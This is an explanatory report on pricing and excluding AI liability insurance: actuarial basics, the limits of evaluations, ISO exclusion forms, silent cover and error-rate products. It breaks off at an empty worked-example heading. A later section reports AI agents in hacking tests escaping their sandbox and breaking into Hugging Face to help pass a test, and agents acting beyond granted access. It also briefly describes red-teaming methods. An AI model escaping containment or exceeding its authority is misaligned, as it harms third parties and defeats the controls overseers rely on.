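# How insurers use AI capability and safety evaluations

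## How insurers price liability, and what AI evaluations measure

Liability insurance pays what a business owes to others when its products or services harm them, and usually covers its legal defence costs too. Businesses now want this cover for AI systems, both for chatbots that answer customers and for agents, which place orders, move money or change software with little human oversight. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% saw a need for it (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). The harm can be quite mundane. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it.

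Insurers normally price liability from past claims. They have few claims involving AI systems, and those few involve models that customers may no longer use. Some insurers therefore look at evaluations, the tests that developers and outside firms run to learn how well an AI system works, how it fails and what harm it could do. Many of these tests exist to help a developer decide whether to release a model, whereas an insurer first has to decide what premium to charge.

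### Pooling and the premium

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million liability loss (the numbers are invented). No single firm can sensibly budget for that, but an insurer can pool the risk by covering all of them. It would expect ten losses a year, or $10 million, which comes to $10,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, the total is far more predictable than any one firm's losses. The insurer will usually see between four and sixteen claims a year, and with 100,000 such firms the number will usually be within about 6% of the expected 1,000.

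Actuaries break the expected loss into parts. Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, here 1% per firm per year. Severity is the cost of a loss once it has happened. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, work it out for 7,500 claims with $18.75 million of reported losses: $2,500 per claim. Exposure is the amount of activity that can produce a loss, and a frequency means nothing until somebody has chosen the unit. For an AI system the unit could be a year of operation, a conversation or a payment. Insurers mostly fall back on company size or revenue, which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, call crude, since a firm that now and then summarises internal documents can have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. (Their blueprint for AI insurance has some forty authors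 from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells such insurance, so its optimism about the market deserves a small discount.)

Individual losses vary around the average severity, and two standard policy terms limit how much of each loss the insurer pays. With a deductible, the policyholder pays the first part of each loss. A limit caps what the insurer will pay, per claim or for the whole year. Suppose a firm must pay the first $50,000 of a loss and the insurer then pays up to $500,000. On a $1 million judgment, the firm would pay $500,000, made up of the first $50,000 and the $450,000 left after the insurer's payment. The insurer would pay the same $500,000 if the judgment were $100 million, which matters a good deal when nobody knows how bad the worst AI loss could be.

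An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss of $10,000 per firm would lose money in about two years out of five, even before paying salaries, so the premium has to be higher. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), the professional body for actuaries in this branch of insurance, teaches that the premium is the sum of losses, the cost of handling claims, underwriting expenses and profit. It stresses that the premium should cover the losses expected on the next twelve months' policies, not recoup past payouts. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, an open actuarial textbook, adds the cost of capital, which is the return investors want on money the insurer keeps in reserve for bad years.

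Uncertainty raises the price of insurance because insurers need capital to cover unusually bad years. Regulators typically want an insurer to be able to survive a year so bad that it comes only once in 200 years. For the 1,000 firms, such a year brings about 19 claims, so the insurer needs roughly $9 million beyond its expected losses. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, each policy costs $900 more. That increase is tolerable only while the firms' losses are independent.

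Insurers buy insurance themselves. A reinsurer takes over part of the risk, across a whole class of policies or for one large policy, which lets the insurer sell more policies or survive a year of heavier losses.

Liability claims also arrive late. A patient may sue years after treatment. Some liability policies therefore cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the harm occurred, and Werner and Modlin note that this shortens the forecast period and lowers the pricing risk. The delay is a bigger problem for AI, because the deployer will probably have replaced the model by the time a court decides how much its mistake cost.

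### Who carries the risk and who judges it

The policyholder is often a deployer, a company that uses an AI system in its own business, such as a bank with a customer-service agent. The deployer may have built the agent or bought it from a smaller developer. The agent usually runs on a model from a vendor such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The vendor usually isn't a party to the policy, even though its model may cause the loss.

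The deployer's broker takes the risk to insurers. At Lloyd's of London, where many insurers do business side by side, the broker discusses premium and terms with an underwriter, who decides whether to insure the risk and at what price. HMRC's *LLM1100*, a page in the British tax authority's internal manual, explains that an underwriter may accept only a percentage of the risk, and that others then sign for portions of the rest.

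The underwriter often does not work for the company that will pay the claims. An insurer can delegate its authority to a managing general agent (MGA), which sets terms and issues policies on the insurer's behalf. Lloyd's calls such a firm a coverholder and reports in *Delegated Authorities* that delegated business makes up about 45% of the market's premium income. The share looks higher in AI insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found that MGAs, including Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Vouch, dominate the market for affirmative cover, in which the policy expressly covers AI losses. The MGA therefore reads the test results, while a separate insurer bears the loss. The reinsurer is further removed and sees the whole portfolio but little about any one system.

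*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent audits of AI developers give insurers the standardised, quantifiable risk data they need. Audits may come to do this, but the auditing trade is uneven at present. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the United Kingdom, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation service. They also point out that these firms have little money at stake in being right, whereas an insurer that relies on a bad audit loses money.

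### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer that estimates the average loss correctly can still lose money if it can't tell careful applicants from careless ones. Suppose half the applicants have an expected loss of $5,000 a year, because they filter their chatbot's answers and have a person review the doubtful ones, and the other half have an expected loss of $15,000. If the insurer charges everyone for a $10,000 risk, the careful firms will leave because the price is too high for them, and the insurer will be left covering $15,000 risks at a $10,000 price. This is adverse selection. In the Geneva Association survey, Jia and colleagues found more demand for insurance among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures, which they read as a hint of adverse selection. Heavy use is weak evidence of it, because an underwriter can ask about use and charge for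 it. The more serious problem is past failures that applicants don't disclose, since the underwriter can't include them in the price.

Moral hazard arises after the sale. For example, a firm that has two employees checking its chatbot's answers might buy a policy and then move them to other work because it expects the insurer to pay for mistakes. A deductible helps because the firm still pays part of every loss.

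Insurers also face accumulation risk, where one event causes many claims at once. Suppose all 1,000 firms in the earlier example use the same model, and the 1% is now the chance that a faulty update makes it give every firm's customers the same ruinous advice. The expected loss per firm is still $10,000, but the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. To survive a 1-in-200 year, it needs about $990 million of capital instead of $9 million. At the same 10% return, that adds $99,000 to the price of each policy, about ten times the expected loss. The frequency and severity per firm have not changed, so a test of one firm's chatbot, however good, would give the same result in both cases.

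Insurance theorists have lists of the conditions under which a risk is insurable, and most of them descend from one that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. Leung and colleagues condense it to six:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can assess their probability and severity.
3. Losses are independent of one another, so that pooling works.
4. The maximum possible loss is bounded.
5. The premium is acceptable to both the buyer and the insurer.
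6. The loss does not come from the policyholder's own intentional act, and moral hazard is under control.

Some kinds of loss fail the fourth condition because their severity distribution has so heavy a tail that its mean is infinite. The average of past claims then never settles, because eventually a new claim is far larger than all the earlier ones combined. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that insurability is compromised where cyber losses behave this way. A policy limit makes the insurer's risk finite again, but the policyholder still bears any loss above the limit.

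Berliner's original list, which Jia and colleagues set out as nine criteria, includes one for information asymmetry, the gap between what the applicant knows about its risk and what the insurer can find out. The condensed list above covers moral hazard in its sixth condition but has no separate condition for adverse selection. This omission is unfortunate because narrowing the information gap is the most obvious way an evaluation could help an insurer.

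Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination (a model's confident statement of something false) and model drift (the decline in a model's accuracy as the world departs from its training data) both meet all six conditions. They judge that dependence on a few model vendors fails three, because losses are not independent, the maximum loss is not bounded, and no premium works for both insurer and customer. Jia and colleagues are more pessimistic about generative AI as a whole. They single out excessive maximum losses, large average losses and information asymmetry, and they think the frequency of losses is hard to estimate for now.

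The assessments disagree partly because one covers a single peril and the other a whole technology. But the favorable ratings for hallucination also rest on weak evidence. Leung and colleagues call its severity "at least partially assessable", and they consider pricing feasible because several insurers already quote for it. A quote shows that an insurer is willing to sell cover, but only the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) will show whether the price is right, after some years of claims. Such judgments also become outdated quickly. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) rated the independence of losses as satisfied, without qualification, for its diagnostic system. Three years later, independence is the condition that worries insurers most when many of their clients share a vendor.

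### What the tests report

Actuaries have a standard way to handle thin data, which they call credibility. They give the policyholder's own claims record a weight Z between 0 and 1, and give the remaining weight to some related body of data:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × related data

A large haulier with decades of accidents on file has a Z near 1, while a company that recently deployed its first AI agent has a Z near 0, so its price depends almost entirely on the related data. Insurers may be able to estimate severity from ordinary claims. Trout and colleagues argue that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who does, and the same goes for data breaches or bad financial advice. Insurers have no such substitute for frequency, because an employee's error rate can't be used to predict a chatbot's. Test results might fill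 this gap, though some kinds of test suit this purpose much better than others.

The crudest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can give to any model, so scores can be compared between models and over time. Underwriters can use benchmarks to sort applicants roughly and spot trends. Benchmarks don't cover the applicant's own instructions to the model, data, filters or customers. Trout and colleagues rate them as less useful for pricing a specific deployment, which seems right.

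A performance evaluation comes much closer to what insurers need to set prices. Testers give the system, as the deployer has built it, the kind of work it will do, and record how often and in what ways it fails. Trout and colleagues compare the results to an actuarial table generated by simulation, and they want insurers to base prices on them until real tables exist.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 4 of 1,000 test conversations. The best estimate of the failure rate is 0.4%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1%. Over a million real conversations, that means between 1,000 and 10,000 harmful answers. Even zero failures in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million. More test runs easily narrow the range, but they don't make the test conversations more like real ones or show how many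 harmful answers lead to a claim. Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot never sue. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) is about how to convert what an agent does into what an insurer would pay, and notes that earlier legal and policy work had left this conversion outside the contract.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail. They may hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, or wear down a chatbot's refusals over many messages. The result is a list of weaknesses and of the worst outcomes the testers could bring about, such as the most sensitive records they could extract or the largest payment they could trigger. Trout and colleagues hold that this bounds the upper end of severity. That seems too strong. If testers extract the customer database, the underwriter knows that the worst case is at least that bad. If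 they fail to extract it, the underwriter knows that these testers failed with the methods of that month, and the same blueprint wants the tests repeated regularly because methods of attack change from month to month. Red teaming also yields no frequency by itself. An attack that works one time in five produces no losses if nobody tries it and a great many if thousands do. (A relative of red teaming, chaos testing, has no attacker in it. Engineers corrupt one agent's output on purpose and watch whether the fault spreads to the others.)

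A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including harmful tasks that no legitimate customer would give it. For example, it may test whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software, or give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Testers usually try to draw out the model's best performance, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, because they want to know the most it can do. For an insurer, the result indicates how severe a loss could be. It doesn't show how many people will get access to the model, how many of them will attempt the task, or whose policy would have to pay.

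Nobody yet knows how well any of these scores predict claims. Trout and colleagues still recommend them as an input to pricing, and they list finding out which evaluation methods are most predictive as one of the tasks for the market's early years. Their recommendation rests on the argument that a test of the current system must be a better guide than the claims record of an obsolete one, and hardly any claims data exist to check this.

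### A release gate and an underwriting decision

A release gate is a developer's rule that it may release a model only if test results stay below a threshold or certain safeguards are in place. The rule produces a yes-or-no decision about one model on one date. Suppose the threshold is a harmful answer in 1% of test conversations. Models at 0.1% and 0.4% both pass, and the developer then has no further use for the difference. An underwriter, however, would expect four times the loss from the second model.

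Errors also have different consequences for the two decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model can test under the worst conditions it can think of and accept some delay if the result overstates the danger. An underwriter loses customers to competitors by overstating a risk and loses money on claims by understating it, so a figure with a deliberate safety margin is a poor basis for a price.

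The gate tests the model as the vendor ships it, but the underwriter insures a deployment. Trout and colleagues give the example of two agents with the same model and the same guardrails, one that trades on its own for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm. The model's pass at the gate applies equally to both. The underwriter wants to know whether customers talk to the system, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, what a person checks, which data and tools it can reach, and who in the company is responsible for it.

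Insurers commonly set a base rate for a class of business and adjust it up or down for each applicant. A test that ranks applicants correctly is useful for the adjustment even if its absolute failure rates are wrong, provided every applicant took the same test under the same conditions. The insurer must then get the base rate from another source. Pass/fail release tests that every applicant passed don't help with the adjustment, because they don't show which applicants are riskier.

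The hardest problem is that AI systems can change during the period of cover. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026), a review of insurance for electricity grids, states the classical requirement that an insurer must be able to estimate future losses, and keep updating the estimate, over that period. A liability policy usually runs for a year. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, which would make it eight times as long at renewal as at the start. A given deployer's agent may not change that fast, but the deployer can switch to the vendor's new model, connect another tool or rewrite the instructions at any time, and the underwriter's test report then describes a system that is no longer in use. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report,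 says that the way these models evolve makes it difficult even to determine the right moment for underwriting.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers repeat the tests, for instance every quarter, and eventually collect usage data directly from model vendors. Quarterly tests shorten the time that an insurer's file is out of date, but small policyholders may not want to pay for them. An underwriter who still distrusts the results can lower the policy's limit, raise the deductible, or require the deployer to report any change of model. The underwriter can also exclude AI from the policy, which requires no testing.

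## AI exclusions: what insurers do when they cannot measure the risk

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy's coverage. Insurers usually add one by endorsement, a page that changes the terms of a standard policy. In the United States, much of the standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three endorsements that exclude generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big “I”, an American association of insurance agents.

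### What the standard forms remove

Two of the forms change the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the basic liability cover of most American businesses. Coverage A of that policy pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and some disputes over advertising ideas. The third form changes a separate cover for harm from products already sold or jobs finished.

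| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI | What the insurer still pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | Claims with no link to generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury | Bodily injury and property damage, even if generative AI caused them |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the products and completed operations cover | Claims under the firm's CGL policy, unless that has its own exclusion |

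Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure him. The shop pays the damages itself if its policy includes CG 40 47, but its insurer pays if the policy includes CG 40 48 instead. If the chatbot falsely tells other people that the customer is a thief, both forms exclude the defamation claim. Neither form would have affected Air Canada, because its passenger lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and general liability insurance doesn't cover purely financial losses. Firms buy errors and omissions (E&O) insurance for those.

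The forms, reprinted in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", and give text, images, audio, video and code as examples. Because "responses" is a loose term, an insurer could argue that the definition covers a credit-scoring model, which creates no content in the ordinary sense but does respond to each application. A defence lawyer told Insurance Journal that courts have yet to decide a leading case on these issues (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

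The broadest wording in the forms is "arising out of", which American courts usually take to require only some causal connection, so AI need not be the main cause of the loss. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate or design decision on a job. If that use contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. The law firm Lathrop GPM thinks that even incidental use may be enough to trigger the exclusion, whether the policyholder built the tool or bought it. Some other exclusions apply only to claims "for" something, which is usually narrower, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to check this wording.

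The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for E&O policies and for policies that protect directors and officers (D&O) or the trustees of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that an allegation is enough. A plaintiff who adds a sentence about AI to a complaint could leave the defendant without cover. The exclusion also extends to the policyholder's own policies and procedures on AI. These presumably include a company's testing programme, so a claim that it tested its chatbot badly would be excluded too.

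### Filed, approved and used

An insurer must usually file a new form with each state's regulator. It can use the form once the regulator approves it or, in some states, once a deadline passes without an objection. The insurer then decides which policies to attach the form to. Reports about AI exclusions often mix up these steps.

The best count of filings comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning the insurer may use the form in that state. An insurer that files one form in 49 states can produce 49 records without attaching the form to a single policy. Three weeks later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) used the same 2,369 records to support the claim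 in its title. The claim may well be true, but the records don't show how many policies carry the exclusion.

CSIS cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers by April 2026. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found an approval rate of just over 41% for roughly the same months, according to the agents' association Big “I” in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. It also found that regulators had rejected less than 1%, so the rest were probably still pending. Both sources suggest that regulators approve nearly all the requests they decide on. The few refusals were mostly for overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, conflicts with state AI laws, or clauses that would free the insurer from its duty to defend the policyholder in court.

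It is much less clear how many policies contain an exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG has filed an exclusion but, according to CSIS, has no current plans to use it. Insurers often file forms to keep them in reserve, as Big “I” explains, and may add them only to the policies of customers that look especially risky. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews counted were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a firm's ordinary policy has reached its limit. These insurers seem to worry more about rare, very large losses than about routine ones.

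Before the forms took effect, a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo sells AI cover to firms whose ordinary policies exclude AI risks, so he had a commercial interest in that outcome. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, November 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked theirs. Nobody appears to have published a count of policies that would test the prediction.

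### Silent cover

Silent cover arises when a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, so the insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never considered. For example, a bakery's liability premium is based on decades of slips, burns and food poisoning, and includes nothing for the AI agent that now takes its orders. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". CSIS also cites an estimate by AIUC that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells explicit AI cover and may benefit from a high estimate, but even a much lower share would mean insurers carry a lot of risk for no premium.

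Insurers faced a similar problem in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and some of them claimed under property policies that were not written with malware in mind. Insurers called the problem "silent cyber". As Leung and colleagues recount, Lloyd's then required property reinsurers in its market to state by 2020 whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. The ISO forms are a similar move, but Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in general liability policies. This time no insurer offered a replacement on forms approved by state regulators. The dedicated AI policies on sale, some of which insure a model's measured error rate, mostly come from MGAs.

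Silent AI cover is also harder to define. Leung and colleagues observe that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background. The law firm Fenwick explains in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cover normally depends on the legal nature of the claim. For example, a biased hiring tool leads to an employment claim, and a leak of customer records leads to a cyber claim. An AI exclusion depends on the technology instead. If every policy a firm holds has an AI exclusion, a single incident can fall outside all of the policies.

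### Why a good test result doesn't help

Suppose two insurance brokerages use chatbots to answer customers. One has run 10,000 test conversations, found harmful answers in 0.1% of them and had staff review every doubtful case. The other has done no testing, and its chatbot gives harmful answers 4% of the time. If their insurer adds the exclusion CG 40 47 to both policies, both brokerages lose the same cover, because the exclusion contains no threshold that the first could meet.

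All three ISO forms are optional, so an evaluation could still influence whether the insurer attaches the form. But the insurer would need to know something about the applicant's AI. According to CSIS, a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers collected little data on AI use during underwriting and often couldn't tell whether a client used AI at all. Without that information, an insurer can't make use of a failure rate. The Insuraviews analysts expect that insurers will eventually split their exclusions into blanket exclusions and exclusions that restore cover for AI use that the client discloses and an auditor can check. The second kind could restore cover for the brokerage with the careful tests.

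Insurers have a reasonable case for the blanket exclusion. They collected no premium for AI losses, they can't estimate them, and they face accumulation risk because many of their clients depend on the same few models. Lam adds that underwriters who can't exclude a new risk "might just walk away" from the client, whereas with the exclusion the bakery keeps its cover for burns.

Correlated losses don't justify exclusions this broad, though. A builder's bad estimate is one loss at one firm, and an exclusion limited to failures at a model vendor would address the correlated losses and leave the builder covered. Insurers' ignorance of how their clients use AI is a better argument for a broad exclusion, but they could reduce that ignorance by asking.

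Brokers dislike broad AI exclusions because it is hard to tell how far AI caused a loss. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Nick Studer, a senior executive at the broker Marsh, expects it to be impossible to separate AI from the other causes. If so, insurers and their clients will argue over AI's part in every large claim. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that there had been very little claim activity so far. Brokers make money when clients buy cover, which gives them a reason to oppose exclusions, but Studer's point about causes still holds.

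CSIS argues that an activity a business can't insure is, for many businesses, effectively prohibited, and that exclusions will therefore slow the adoption of AI. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. In a survey that Rosanes cites, the share of building contractors reporting a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while the exclusions were spreading through the policies that contractors buy. This is weak evidence against CSIS, because a contractor who hasn't noticed the exclusion has no reason to change anything. Any slowdown would come after insurers refuse the first few claims.

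*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI website but not written on the OECD's behalf, proposes that insurers require risk management instead of excluding AI. Clients would document their models, test them adversarially and plan for incidents in return for cover and perhaps a lower premium. The proposal follows the example of cyber insurance, which uses long questionnaires about security. Whether those questionnaires improved security is disputed, and a requirement is worth little to an insurer that can't check it. CSIS recognises this difficulty and wants governments to license independent organisations to do the checking.

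An uninsured firm has the strongest financial reason to test its chatbot because it will pay for every mistake itself, so an exclusion creates no moral hazard. The main harm falls on firms that would have bought cover at a fair price, and on injured customers whose claims are bigger than the firm can pay.

### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues tried to map this market threat by threat. They took 55 threats, mostly from published security catalogues, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older lines such as cyber and D&O, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency. The coders discussed their disagreements and gave any combination they couldn't settle the more cautious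 code.

For 969 combinations they found no public position. The other 461 divided into 243 affirmative, 127 silent and 91 excluded. From these Leung and colleagues derive four tiers:

1. Threats that several products expressly cover, such as hallucination, copyright infringement and model drift.
2. Threats left mostly to silent cover, such as employees' use of AI tools without permission.
3. Threats that insurers actively exclude. Berkley's absolute exclusion accounts for 39 of the excluded combinations, and exclusions for architects and other design professionals for 33.
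4. Threats outside conventional insurance. One is an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out, so that an attacker can trick it into leaking the data. The others are false claims by a company about its own AI, and dependence on a few model vendors.

The third tier reflects insurers' choices more than the nature of the risks, since other insurers cover many of the same threats.

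The study codes insurers' public statements, not their contract terms. If a product page names hallucination, the study codes the combination as affirmative, even if the policy contains conditions that would defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues say their affirmative count is an upper bound.

They were much stricter with exclusions. They coded the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, while acknowledging that "arising out of", read literally, would exclude far more. This choice affects one of their main findings, that affirmative positions outnumber silent and excluded ones combined, by 243 to 218. Coding the ISO forms as excluding as many threats as Berkley's exclusion does would add 36 exclusions. If none of those combinations now has a position, the second number would rise to 254 and the finding would reverse. The totals also count every combination equally, though AIUC, a start-up,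 has 44 affirmative ones and the ISO forms, which any American insurer that uses ISO wording can adopt, have three exclusions. The study is a useful guide to which threats insurers advertise cover for, but readers can infer little from its totals about how much cover businesses have.

A different table, which CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, gives a far gloomier picture. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Many of these exclusions probably don't withdraw any existing cover. For example, an employment policy would not pay for a patent dispute even if AI were not involved.

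Leung and colleagues also report a companion paper's comparison of advertised cover with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly cover model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents, and three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift is gradual and seldom makes the news, so its absence from the record probably reflects how people collect incidents. Still, insurers don't seem to have based their choice of what to cover on how often each type of incident happens.

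### When agents under test broke into real companies

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its systems for about four days. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. As CSIS recounts, OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment with their safety guardrails off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that should have contained them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models. None of these incidents caused reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests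 AI models, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

Cyber insurance pays a firm's own costs after a security incident, such as investigation, recovery and lost income, and often its liability to others. Reuters found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording to see whether an AI agent fits their definition of an attacker. It usually should for a victim in Hugging Face's position, because somebody else's software broke in without permission, and it would be odd if cover depended on whether a person was controlling it directly. A policy that defines an attacker as a "person" could still cause a dispute.

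A firm's own agent is a harder case. Reuters describes a company that gives an agent network access to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. No outside attacker is involved and the company granted the access, so it is doubtful that the access was "unauthorized". An insurer could reply that permission to repair a flaw does not include permission to exploit it, just as an employee with a key to the office may not take the files home. But many policies expressly cover dishonest employees. CSIS mentions advice to security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user", because if the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

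CSIS says insurers again responded to these incidents with exclusions. Its main evidence is that Verisk confirmed on July 10 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, but this was 11 days before OpenAI's admission and can't have been a response to it. Reuters, which spoke to eight executives and to analysts, found that insurers were mostly clarifying existing wording. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI helped to cause it. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, for a failure of one model that hits many firms at once and for costly decisions by an agent that works as designed. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the cyber insurer Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized firms a policy from January 2027 that covers losses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts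 without a required approval. A firm claiming on this policy won't need to show that there was an attacker.

For an underwriter, each of these break-ins was a near miss, a failure that could have led to a large claim but, as far as anyone has reported, didn't. One near miss is enough to show that a policy's wording has a gap, because it proves that this kind of failure can happen. It is much less useful for setting a price, because it adds nothing to the record of claims and shows nothing about how large a loss would be, except that the agents reached systems where they could have done serious damage.

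It doesn't give a frequency either. If developers had run 1,000 comparable tests and agents had escaped from two, the rate would be 0.2% per test, but the public learns only about the escapes. The UK institute did publish its total, which gives a rate of about 8% (10 runs in 122). That rate applies to particular models in safety tests, not to a bank's customer-service agent. CSIS wants the federal government to build a database of AI incidents modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. Developers and deployers would also have to report how many agents they ran without incident before anyone could calculate a frequency.

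## Munich Re and Armilla: insuring a model's measured error rate

Munich Re, a German company and one of the world's largest reinsurers, began insuring the accuracy of AI models in 2018, well before other insurers started excluding AI. The first policy under the product, which it calls aiSure, covered a fraud-detection model. Banham (2022), in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*, reports that aiSure had few buyers at first, but that by 2021 business had grown enough for Munich Re to form a dedicated team.

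The typical buyer sells an AI model and guarantees its performance. If the model falls short, the vendor owes its customers compensation and Munich Re bears the cost. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a 2024 white paper, gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. Another version of aiSure pays a firm for its own losses from a model it uses, such as one that inspects finished cars for a carmaker. Payment doesn't depend on a lawsuit, because the cover requires "no legal liability element", according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The insurer doesn't have to estimate how many wrong answers will end in court.

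### From a test to a payout

The vendor and its customer first have to agree on what counts as a failure. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that sells aiSure cover, gives examples of guarantees: a property valuation within 10% of the final sale price, or a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects. A single number can be misleading, though. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), an academic paper on pricing cover for yes-or-no classifiers, notes that people can change the error rates by moving the decision boundary (the score at which the model flags a case). A fraud detector that blocks every payment catches 100% of fraud, so a sensible guarantee also limits false alarms.

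The insurer also needs data that resemble the model's future work. Bertram says that underwriting requires historical records of the model's predictions and the actual outcomes. Munich Re also examines how the vendor trains, monitors and updates the model. According to *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), slides by Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI in North America, assessors look in the performance data for stress test results and for variation over time and between subsets. Subsets matter because a detector might catch 98% of card fraud but only 80% of fraud in bank transfers, and its overall score would then be too high for a customer that handles mostly transfers.

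The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to count mistakes in cases where the right answer is known. But a new customer may have thousands of transactions and no record yet of which were fraudulent. In *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Stanford University and Munich Re used five collections of images to test ways of estimating the error rate when the right answers are unknown. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, but these probabilities are often too high. The researchers corrected them using a smaller set of cases with known answers, then averaged the corrected chance of error over the new cases. No method was the most accurate for every model and collection. Isotonic regression, a common method, was often accurate but tended to underestimate the risk. The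 researchers' own method usually overestimated it, which they prefer in safety-critical uses. An insurer would also rather overestimate, but every overestimate makes the guarantee more expensive.

The insurer then agrees to a threshold, usually somewhat worse than the expected performance, and writes it into the policy. Prosiegel describes the business as "insuring the risk of errors above expectation". During the year, the parties keep comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and the insurer pays if performance falls below the threshold. Reinsurance News calls the structure "parametric-like", after policies that pay when a measurement such as wind speed crosses a set line. Claims can be settled quickly because the parties can check performance data instead of conducting a long investigation.

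### A worked example

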